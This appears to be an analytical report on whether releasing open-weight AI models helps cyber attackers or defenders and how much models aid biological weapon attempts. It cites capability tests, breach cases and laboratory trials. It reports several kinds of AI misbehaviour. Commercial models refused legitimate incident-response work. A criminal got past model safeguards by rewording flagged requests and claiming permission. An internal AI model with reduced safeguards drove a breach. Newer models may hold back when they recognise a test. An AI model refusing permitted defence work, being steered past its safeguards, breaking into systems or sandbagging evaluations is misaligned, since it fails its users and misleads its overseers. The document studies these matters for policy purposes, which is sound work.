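| One run on a simulated network (100 million tokens, or pieces of text) | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
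| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The $1.19 is the price of one attempt, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the company network as Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. Prices for short tasks are a fairer comparison, though tasks that two models always solve are probably the easier ones. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Low prices matter a lot to a maintainer who wants to scan a large program after every change, and they also help a criminal who wants to try many targets.

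AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. All the models may have done better than they would on real networks, because the simulated ones had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. More importantly for defenders, AISI tested finding and proving flaws but did not score any model's ability to write or validate a fix. Writing a patch is mostly ordinary programming, so the closest evidence on fixing is Raschka's estimate that leading open models trail by two to six months in general capability.

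Open models may be further behind closed ones at building exploits than at finding and fixing flaws. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer open model, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. If open models are nearly as good as closed ones at finding and fixing flaws but much worse at exploiting them, releasing them will tend to favor defenders. This hypothesis is reasonable, but Kimi 2.5's weak results at finding flaws count against it, and open models may catch up at exploitation with the next release.

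AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The large jumps of April 2026 came from two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic restricted the latter to selected users. If defenders use such models to find and fix flaws now, fewer will remain for a comparable open model to find later. Open weights would then mostly help defenders who cannot get, afford or safely use the closed models.

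### Downloading a model and running it

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can afford the 64 or more chips that its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends for running it. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips cost $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million for a year of continuous use. In 2023, Seger and colleagues put the cost for the largest Llama 2 model at about $4 an hour. GLM-5.2 is smaller than Kimi K3 but still has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has.

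Users without the hardware to run an open model can pay a hosting company to run it for them. This makes the model cheap to try, and customers can switch hosts if one shuts its service down. But their data goes to an outside company, which can monitor or refuse their requests. Much of the difference between open weights and a commercial service depends on being able to run the model privately.

Commey adds this difference to the welfare model by giving each group a delay between the release of the weights and its first effective use of them. A group gains the capability when its delay ends or when it finds a substitute, whichever comes first. Suppose a well-funded criminal group needs one month to get a large model running and a volunteer project needs six. If neither finds a substitute, the release gives the criminals a five-month head start.

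The hardware requirement also slows opportunistic attackers, which counts in favor of release. Commey's version delays only sophisticated attackers and defenders, so it probably overstates early misuse of a model as large as Kimi K3. The protection from the hardware requirement is temporary, because the weights stay available while chips get cheaper.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face had the hardware to run a large model privately when it needed one. The OpenAI models got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved between the company's internal systems over a weekend. An AI-based filter on security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion. They then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

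Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable refused the job, according to Forlini. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, which helped them reconstruct the timeline, trace the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the credentials in it, never left the company.

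This case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate defense when time is short, but it doesn't show whether open models help find or fix flaws, because the job was to read a log. GLM-5.2 had come out only about a month earlier, and an older open model might have done the same work. Hugging Face is also an unusual defender because it has its own AI staff and servers. A commenter on its disclosure reasonably asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a firm with few chips, and this case is not enough to tell.

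The case also cannot show how much open weights help attackers, because the attacker did not need them. OpenAI later reported that the attack came mainly from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

Some people still drew broader conclusions from the episode. Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American companies gain nothing by limiting their models on tasks Chinese models will do. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face was more careful, writing that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

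Refusals could still matter a great deal in Commey's formula, which subtracts safeguard friction from the defensive value of open weights but has no separate term for friction in hosted models. In case (a) of the earlier worked examples, release broke even if sophisticated attackers would otherwise wait about 2.6 years for a substitute. If defenders' substitutes are hosted models and refusals halve their value (an assumed figure), the break-even wait rises to about 11 years, and release becomes the better choice under a much wider range of conditions.

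### Would vetted access have served as well?

Safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff, but similar ones barely slowed a criminal whose case Uren describes. He broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When flagged, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission to test the target. The two cases involved different models, so their refusal rates aren't comparable, but they support Uren's point that nobody can reliably tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work by reading the request alone.

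Vetting supplies some of the missing context. Before the breach, OpenAI had a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, under which it checks who defenders are and relaxes the filters for those it approves. OpenAI added Hugging Face after the breach. In August it expanded its vetted services under the name Daybreak. One tier, Daybreak Blue, offers general-purpose models with the system-level cyber filters removed, and OpenAI recommends it for incident response and malware analysis, according to The Next Web.

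If Hugging Face had joined such a program beforehand, it would probably have met fewer refusals, but the published test results don't show how many fewer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits and getting around login checks. The Daybreak Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model, answered 95%. A model that refuses such requests may still read an attack log, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many of Hugging Face's requests would have been answered.

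Vetted access would not have kept the data inside the company, because staff would have had to send the log, which referred to stolen credentials, to an outside provider. If they had chosen OpenAI, they would have sent it there before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in. A provider can also change its rules or suspend an account during an emergency, and approval is only useful if it comes before the attack.

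Large companies can qualify for access to a closed model more easily than volunteer maintainers, who may not have the necessary paperwork or money. Those who qualify get a model several months ahead of the best open one, and the provider can cut off anyone who abuses it.

Commercial and open-weight models work well together for organizations that can manage both. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious files before they need them and to keep an open-weight model ready on their own machines. Hugging Face gives similar advice. The open-weight model must be good enough for the job, but it need not match the best closed model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models in AISI's tests and was still good enough to read the log.

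## Do software fixes reach users before attackers strike?

A security team with a good model can find a flaw and write a fix in hours, but the fix protects a computer only once someone installs it. Until then, attackers can try to build an exploit and use it. Security researchers call a flaw with a published fix an n-day, because attackers have had some number of days, n, to study it. Defenders can stop attacks on n-days by installing fixes quickly, but zero-days have no fix to install yet.

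Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message and the old one didn't, an attacker knows to send the old version a message that is too long. In open-source projects, the changed code is often public before users can get the new version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this period the patch gap.

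Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. Researchers working for Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could use this delay to attack Firefox. They gave GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public at the time. After one initial instruction, the model picked out the security fixes, chose which flaws to use and built a web page that read a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. The attack worked on all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, and cost about $1,000 per version.

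The open AI model GLM 5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours per version, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Ablon and Bogart found in 2017 that people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit.

The published fixes alone were not enough for the attack. Firefox runs web pages in an isolated process, and the model had to find an unpublished flaw to escape it. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, so how the software is built and shipped matters a lot. A better model might still succeed against Chrome.

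### How fast each side moves

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures time to exploit as the gap between a patch's release and the first observed attack, so the number is negative if the attack came first. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a post on a personal website, collects the averages that Mandiant and Google have published.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
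| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Meanwhile, organizations have taken roughly 48 to 76 days to repair serious flaws in web software, and the post finds little change in that range. The two measures cover different flaws, so the difference between them doesn't show how long a typical computer was open to attack.

Patching can still be useful when the average is negative. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is −7 days, but prompt patching would have stopped the second attack.

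Newer counts show that attacks on flaws with published fixes are becoming more common. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks up to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google observed attacks on only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

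Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so by subtraction n-days rose from about 2.5 to about 7, nearly tripling. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches, but its counts cannot confirm this. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the numbers are small enough for one criminal campaign or one company's disclosure schedule to move them.

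Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, but defenders don't know in advance which ones they will choose. AI may be finding more of the flaws that attackers want. Half of the flaws whose discovery Google attributes to AI let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest, though this difference probably reflects where researchers point their tools. An AI agent used by defenders found such a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

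### The organizations that patch last

Installing security updates two weeks after release would have been too late to stop the BeyondTrust attackers. In a UK government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying them even that quickly.

The paper calls organizations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge". Neglecting security has often been a reasonable bet for them, because hacking a company used to take skilled people, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Suppose a criminal expects to make $2,000 from attacking a small clinic. If the work costs $5,000 in skilled labor, the clinic is safe despite its poor security. If an AI agent can do the same work for $200, the clinic becomes a target without having changed anything. Companies tend to raise security spending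 sharply after an attack succeeds. They have less reason to spend beforehand, because some of the harm from an attack falls on customers whose data the attackers steal.

Since that paper appeared in 2025, criminals have started to work this way. In October 2026, Reuters reported that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and Mandiant found an attack framework that exploited patched flaws without human input.

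*Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives further reasons why automation could favor attackers. Sophisticated attacks have until now taken months of planning, and full automation would let attackers work at machine speed. The best AI is also expensive to run for long periods, and defenders have more software to examine. A company with 500 programs that pays $1,000 to examine each one thoroughly spends $500,000, while an attacker can pick five and spend $5,000. This problem is smallest for widely shared software, because its owner can pay for one examination on behalf of every user, and largest for software that a company wrote for itself.

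Withers's third reason is reliability. The risk of mistakes slows defenders both in writing patches and in installing them. A hospital may have to take a machine out of use, test the update and wait for the manufacturer's approval, because a bad update could harm patients. The operator of an industrial control system may have to wait for a planned shutdown. These delays are sensible, but they leave known flaws open for longer.

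Such equipment can be cheap to attack. After an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working exploits against the same systems. This took 28 minutes and about $6 of AI use, according to the Center for AI Safety. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the real attackers used AI.

Owners of unsupported devices are worse off, since the manufacturer may never produce a fix. They can replace the device or disconnect it, but both cost money. A late patch may not remove an intruder who is already inside. In September, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers of NetScaler, a network product with two flaws under attack, to check their systems for signs of a break-in before installing the update.

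### Gold Eagle

The US government has tried to speed up part of this process. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 calling for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon work on it with companies that volunteer. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said it would prevent duplicate scanning and check that reported flaws are real. Engineers from government and industry would then decide what to fix first.

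Anyone can report a flaw anonymously through a website that Carnegie Mellon University runs, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The site later publishes reported flaws and suggested remedies. Publishing a remedy before users can install it would open another patch gap.

Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day. Companies that share information also need legal protection, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* reported that the main protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026.

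Coverage of Gold Eagle's launch describes plans but gives no results, such as the number of flaws fixed. The most useful figures would be the median times from report to fix and from fix to installation. Gold Eagle might considerably shorten the time to a fix, but it has much less influence over the time to installation, which is where trailing-edge organizations fall behind.

### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, so many serious flaws and attacks became public within a few days that some security specialists called the month "Black October". The name covers both attacks and disclosures of flaws, though disclosing a flaw often prevents an attack.

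The most serious disclosure concerned PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. Two flaws, together named PHP2Shell, could let a remote attacker take control of a web server. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the AI firm Calif found them with OpenAI's models and that Google's security company Wiz found them with its in-house models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work.

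The finders reported the flaws privately in August, and PHP's maintainers spent two months preparing a fix with outside help, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. Details of the exploit leaked before the fix was ready, and Amazon saw someone try to use the flaws four days before they became public. When the fix came out on October 21, the US National Security Agency told website owners to install it at once or take their sites offline. Germany, France and four other European countries temporarily took down some government sites.

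Within days, attackers had used the flaws to break into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions, though these figures do not show how many succeeded. The fix did not cover older versions of PHP, but volunteers, including the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, prepared updates for some of them.

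Several other events added to the alarm. A researcher reported weak security keys at eMudhra, which issues certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. GitLab, which hosts software projects, fixed a flaw of the highest severity. Attackers tampered with a version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, and its maintainers quarantined that version within hours. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of which Anthropic's Claude had apparently helped find. Microsoft also reported that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organizations.

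AI therefore clearly helped find flaws and reportedly helped with some attacks, but there is much less evidence that open-weight models were involved. The models credited with the PHP discoveries belonged to OpenAI and Wiz, and the Center for AI Safety's account of the attacks does not identify the models the criminals used. Open-weight models may have played a larger role than the public evidence suggests, because an attacker who runs one on a private machine leaves no record with a provider. The PHP attackers didn't need a powerful model, because they had already learned a good deal from the leak.

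A cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University argues in the Hindustan Times that this was close to the best case. If a criminal had found the flaws first with an open model, there would have been no private report and no two months to prepare. This is a serious concern, but it assumes that defenders would have missed the flaws even with closed models, which are about half a year ahead in cyber tasks.

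### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, had argued for months that people exaggerated the danger of open models. A few weeks before Black October, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same capability threshold. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of change. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

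On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his earlier claim but admits to being nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works, at considerable expense, though he still expects people to muddle through and patch the immediate problems. He describes his position as closer to the view that open models balance offense and defense.

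His case also relies on the difference between an exploit and actual harm. The Firefox exploit works only if an attacker sets up a malicious page and gets people to visit it, which is feasible but adds a step at which the attack may fail.

Some critics told Lambert that AI safety researchers never predicted a true disaster. He answered by quoting the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. But Lambert accepted that he should have given more credit to people who predicted a new era of instability in more moderate terms.

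Lambert's original test was weak because a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a model and for investigators to find out. Google's counts don't help, since they end in August, the month GLM-5.3 was released. Lambert also takes a report that emergency security teams are strained as a sign that the system is working, but the teams would also be strained if they were losing. Still, the October evidence doesn't refute him. It shows faster discovery and more attacks, both of which he expected, and doesn't link them to open weights.

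In July, Saxe (2026) argued more optimistically in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. Saxe adds that defenders are already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI, while a skilled team of attackers can break into almost any organization without it. This last point fits the worry about trailing-edge organizations. If skilled attackers could already get in anywhere, AI's main contribution to offense may be to let less skilled people attack small targets, which are the least likely to adopt new defenses.

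### A temporary wave or a lasting advantage?

Lambert expects the number of disclosed flaws to climb steeply and eventually level off. This would be a temporary problem. AI would find old flaws faster than people could fix them, but fewer would remain afterward. Attackers would have a lasting advantage if the danger stayed higher than before once the old flaws were gone.

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how the two can occur together. Suppose programmers add 100 new flaws a year to some software, and defenders find a quarter of the remaining hidden flaws each year. The number of hidden flaws settles at 400, because defenders then find 100 a year, as many as programmers add, and publish a fix for each. Suppose also that users take 60 days to install each fix, and attackers need 40 days to build an exploit from it. Each flaw is open to attack for 20 days, so on an average day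 five or six flaws are open (100 × 20/365).

Now suppose AI lets defenders find flaws four times as fast and lets attackers build an exploit in two days. Defenders at first publish 400 fixes a year, and after two months about 60 flaws are open. As the stock of hidden flaws falls toward 100, the rate returns to 100 fixes a year. But each flaw is now open for 58 days, so the number of open flaws settles at about 16, roughly three times the original level.

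Most of the peak is temporary, but the rise from five or six to 16 is lasting. Finding flaws faster would not reverse that rise, though users could do so by installing fixes within 22 days. Defenders also get a lasting benefit, because the hidden stock in which attackers search for zero-days has shrunk by three quarters. If AI-written code doubled the number of new flaws, however, both the hidden stock and the number of open flaws would end up twice as large. The example also treats every flaw as equally attractive to attackers, which is far from true given the one-in-431 figure.

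Four measurements would help to tell the two problems apart.

| Measurement | Transition problem | Lasting attacker advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found in repeated scans of the same project | Fall with each scan | Stay high as new code brings new flaws |
| Flaws per thousand lines of new code | Steady or falling | Rising |
| N-days exploited per month | Peak, then return to earlier levels | Stay high after disclosures level off |
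| Time to install a fix compared with time to exploit it | Installation catches up | Installation stays slower |

The current evidence fits either outcome. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. That is a lot for heavily studied programs, but a single scan doesn't show how many flaws remain. A second scan a year later with an equally good model would be more informative. It should cover new code separately, since *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that even security fixes can introduce flaws.

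At least part of the October wave appears to have come from an old backlog, since the PHP flaws have a long history. Attacks on n-days have grown while repair times have hardly changed, so part of the danger seems likely to last for organizations that patch slowly. Data on installation times by type of organization would be especially valuable, because the average can improve even if hospitals and small firms install fixes no faster.

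If the danger of publishing a model's weights comes mostly from old flaws, delaying release by several months lets defenders remove many of them, which prevents the harm they would have caused. If the danger comes mostly from slow installation of fixes, the same delay only postpones the harm, unless the organizations that patch last use the time to get faster.

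## How much do AI models help someone trying to make a biological weapon?

Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as instructions. In biology, a language model mainly gives advice, so how much it helps depends on what other obstacles the attacker faces.

### A chain of stages

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into stages: planning, getting materials, making or altering the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. The attacker also has to avoid detection throughout. Planning depends mostly on information. Getting materials depends on supplies and on whether sellers screen their customers. Making and preparing the agent depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Release depends on physical conditions and logistics.

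An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Each invented figure below is the chance of passing a stage for someone who has passed the earlier ones. The figures leave out detection to keep the calculation short.

| Stage | No model | Model helps only with planning | Model also doubles the other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 90% | 90% |
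| Getting materials | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Making the agent | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Preparing it | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Release | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 1 in 25,000 | about 1 in 2,800 | about 1 in 170 |

In the middle column, the model makes planning nine times as likely to succeed, so the whole attack is too, but it still almost always fails. A better planning assistant would add very little, because the chance of a good plan can't go above 100%. Doubling the chance of success at each of the other four stages multiplies the attack's overall chance by another 16.

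An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage. If there are three independent ways to get materials and each has a 20% chance of working, the attacker fails only if all three fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If there are also three such routes for release, the chance that the attack in the middle column succeeds rises from 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 470. This is why Anterola and colleagues warn that treating every stage as a single obstacle understates the risk. The increase is smaller if the routes tend to fail together, as they would for someone who lacks skill.

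Expected harm depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds, how many people try, and how much damage a success does. With a 1 in 2,800 chance per attempt, ten attempts a year would produce a successful attack about once every 280 years, compared with once every 2,500 years without the model.

Nobody can replace these invented figures with measured ones, because modern history contains almost no sophisticated biological attacks. Analysts of cyberattacks, by contrast, can check their estimates against breach reports and test networks. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat any numbers for the stages as expert judgments that they cannot check against real attacks. Researchers can, however, measure how much a model helps with particular parts of the chain.

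### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

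The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

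The people with models did somewhat better on other measures. They had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

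After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a modest reduction in the chance of success, no effect, or an increase to about two and a half times. In the same analysis, AI made completing all three core tasks only an estimated 1.3 times as likely, whereas three independent gains of 1.4 would multiply to almost 3.

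The trial was too small given the actual success rates. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The headline result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The participants' records suggest that the models helped so little partly because they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but people who used them more did not do better at that task, the only one with enough successes to test for a link. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show techniques that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people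 with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

In 2026, the trial is mostly useful as a baseline. The work was easier than a real attempt would be because participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But the trial may have understated how useful the models would be to a determined attacker. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, could not study outside the sessions and used chatbots from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues say their result is not an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so it is unknown whether newer models would help more with laboratory work.

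### Why written tests give higher numbers

Models do far better on written tests. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the nonprofit SecureBio with the Center for AI Safety. It asks practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong, typically by having the test-taker pick out every correct statement from a list. Random guessing on a list of five would succeed about once in 32 tries, so scores are low. Anterola and colleagues put the average for expert virologists at about 22% and the score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, at about 52%. A leading model from 2025 had already outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions from their own specialties.

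The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the highest-scoring models, therefore presents the test as a measure of risky knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024, already above the expert average. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had stronger models than GPT-4o and still got little help from them in the laboratory.

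*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how well novices do biology tasks on paper and on a computer with help from models. Participants answered questions from eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets with expert scores.

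Both trials used models from about the same period, so better technology can't explain the difference between a fourfold gain and no clear gain. The tasks differ in that a written question already contains the technical terms and relevant facts, while a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Even on written questions, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests that people were not getting the most out of the models and that some of the gap may close as users improve.

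Writing an attack plan is a task between answering test questions and doing laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had people with a little relevant education write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon during the study, and they were testing a model before its release. Some participants had the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with.

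Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. The experts still rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, but this evidently didn't make the plans much better. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores depend on the experts' judgment of what would have worked.

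An earlier RAND Corporation trial, using models from 2023, also found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Anthropic's own trials, collected by Anterola and colleagues, found larger effects. Opus 4 improved the quality of the laboratory protocols people wrote by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Neither the rise nor the fall is reliable, because the samples were small, the results were reported without uncertainty intervals, and newer models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may hold back.

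### What forecasters make of the evidence

Using such results to estimate the chance of a disaster takes judgment. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026.

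| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% estimate with safeguards comes from the same scenario as the 1.25% estimate, while the 1.5% comes from a different one, so the safeguards did not bring 1.5% down to 0.4%. The safeguards the Forecasting Research Institute describes are also demanding. Frontier models have to be proprietary, with closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is an estimate for a world without open-weight frontier models. Because it covers the AI measures and the DNA screening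 together, it doesn't show how much closing the weights would achieve alone.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute tested OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio and found that it had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the condition has been met and the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%.

A second survey gives a reason to doubt the first. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%. The experts in the first survey may have made the same mistake and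 assumed that a model able to answer virologists' questions could make novices competent.

The same 77 people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, although o3 had already passed the VCT condition. Their definition was slightly broader than the earlier one because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, and it included laboratory accidents. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again, and their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The forecasters disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more.

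Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a large effect in a future trial would change their risk estimates. If 25% of people with models completed the tasks, against 5% of those without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would thus roughly double the estimated risk. It makes sense that the risk rises less than laboratory success, because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles to an attack and the total also includes accidents and attackers who need no help. The forecasters thought a trial result that large was unlikely soon. They expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

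### Open-weight models

Almost all of these results come from closed models, but the laboratory trial is also relevant to open ones. Its participants used models without safety classifiers, which is close to what a person has after downloading an open model and removing its safeguards. If open models trail closed ones by two to six months in general capability, as Raschka estimated, they reached the level of the trial's models by about the start of 2026. A novice can now probably get roughly the same help from an open model as the participants had, and the trial's modest result is the best available estimate of how much difference that help makes in a laboratory.

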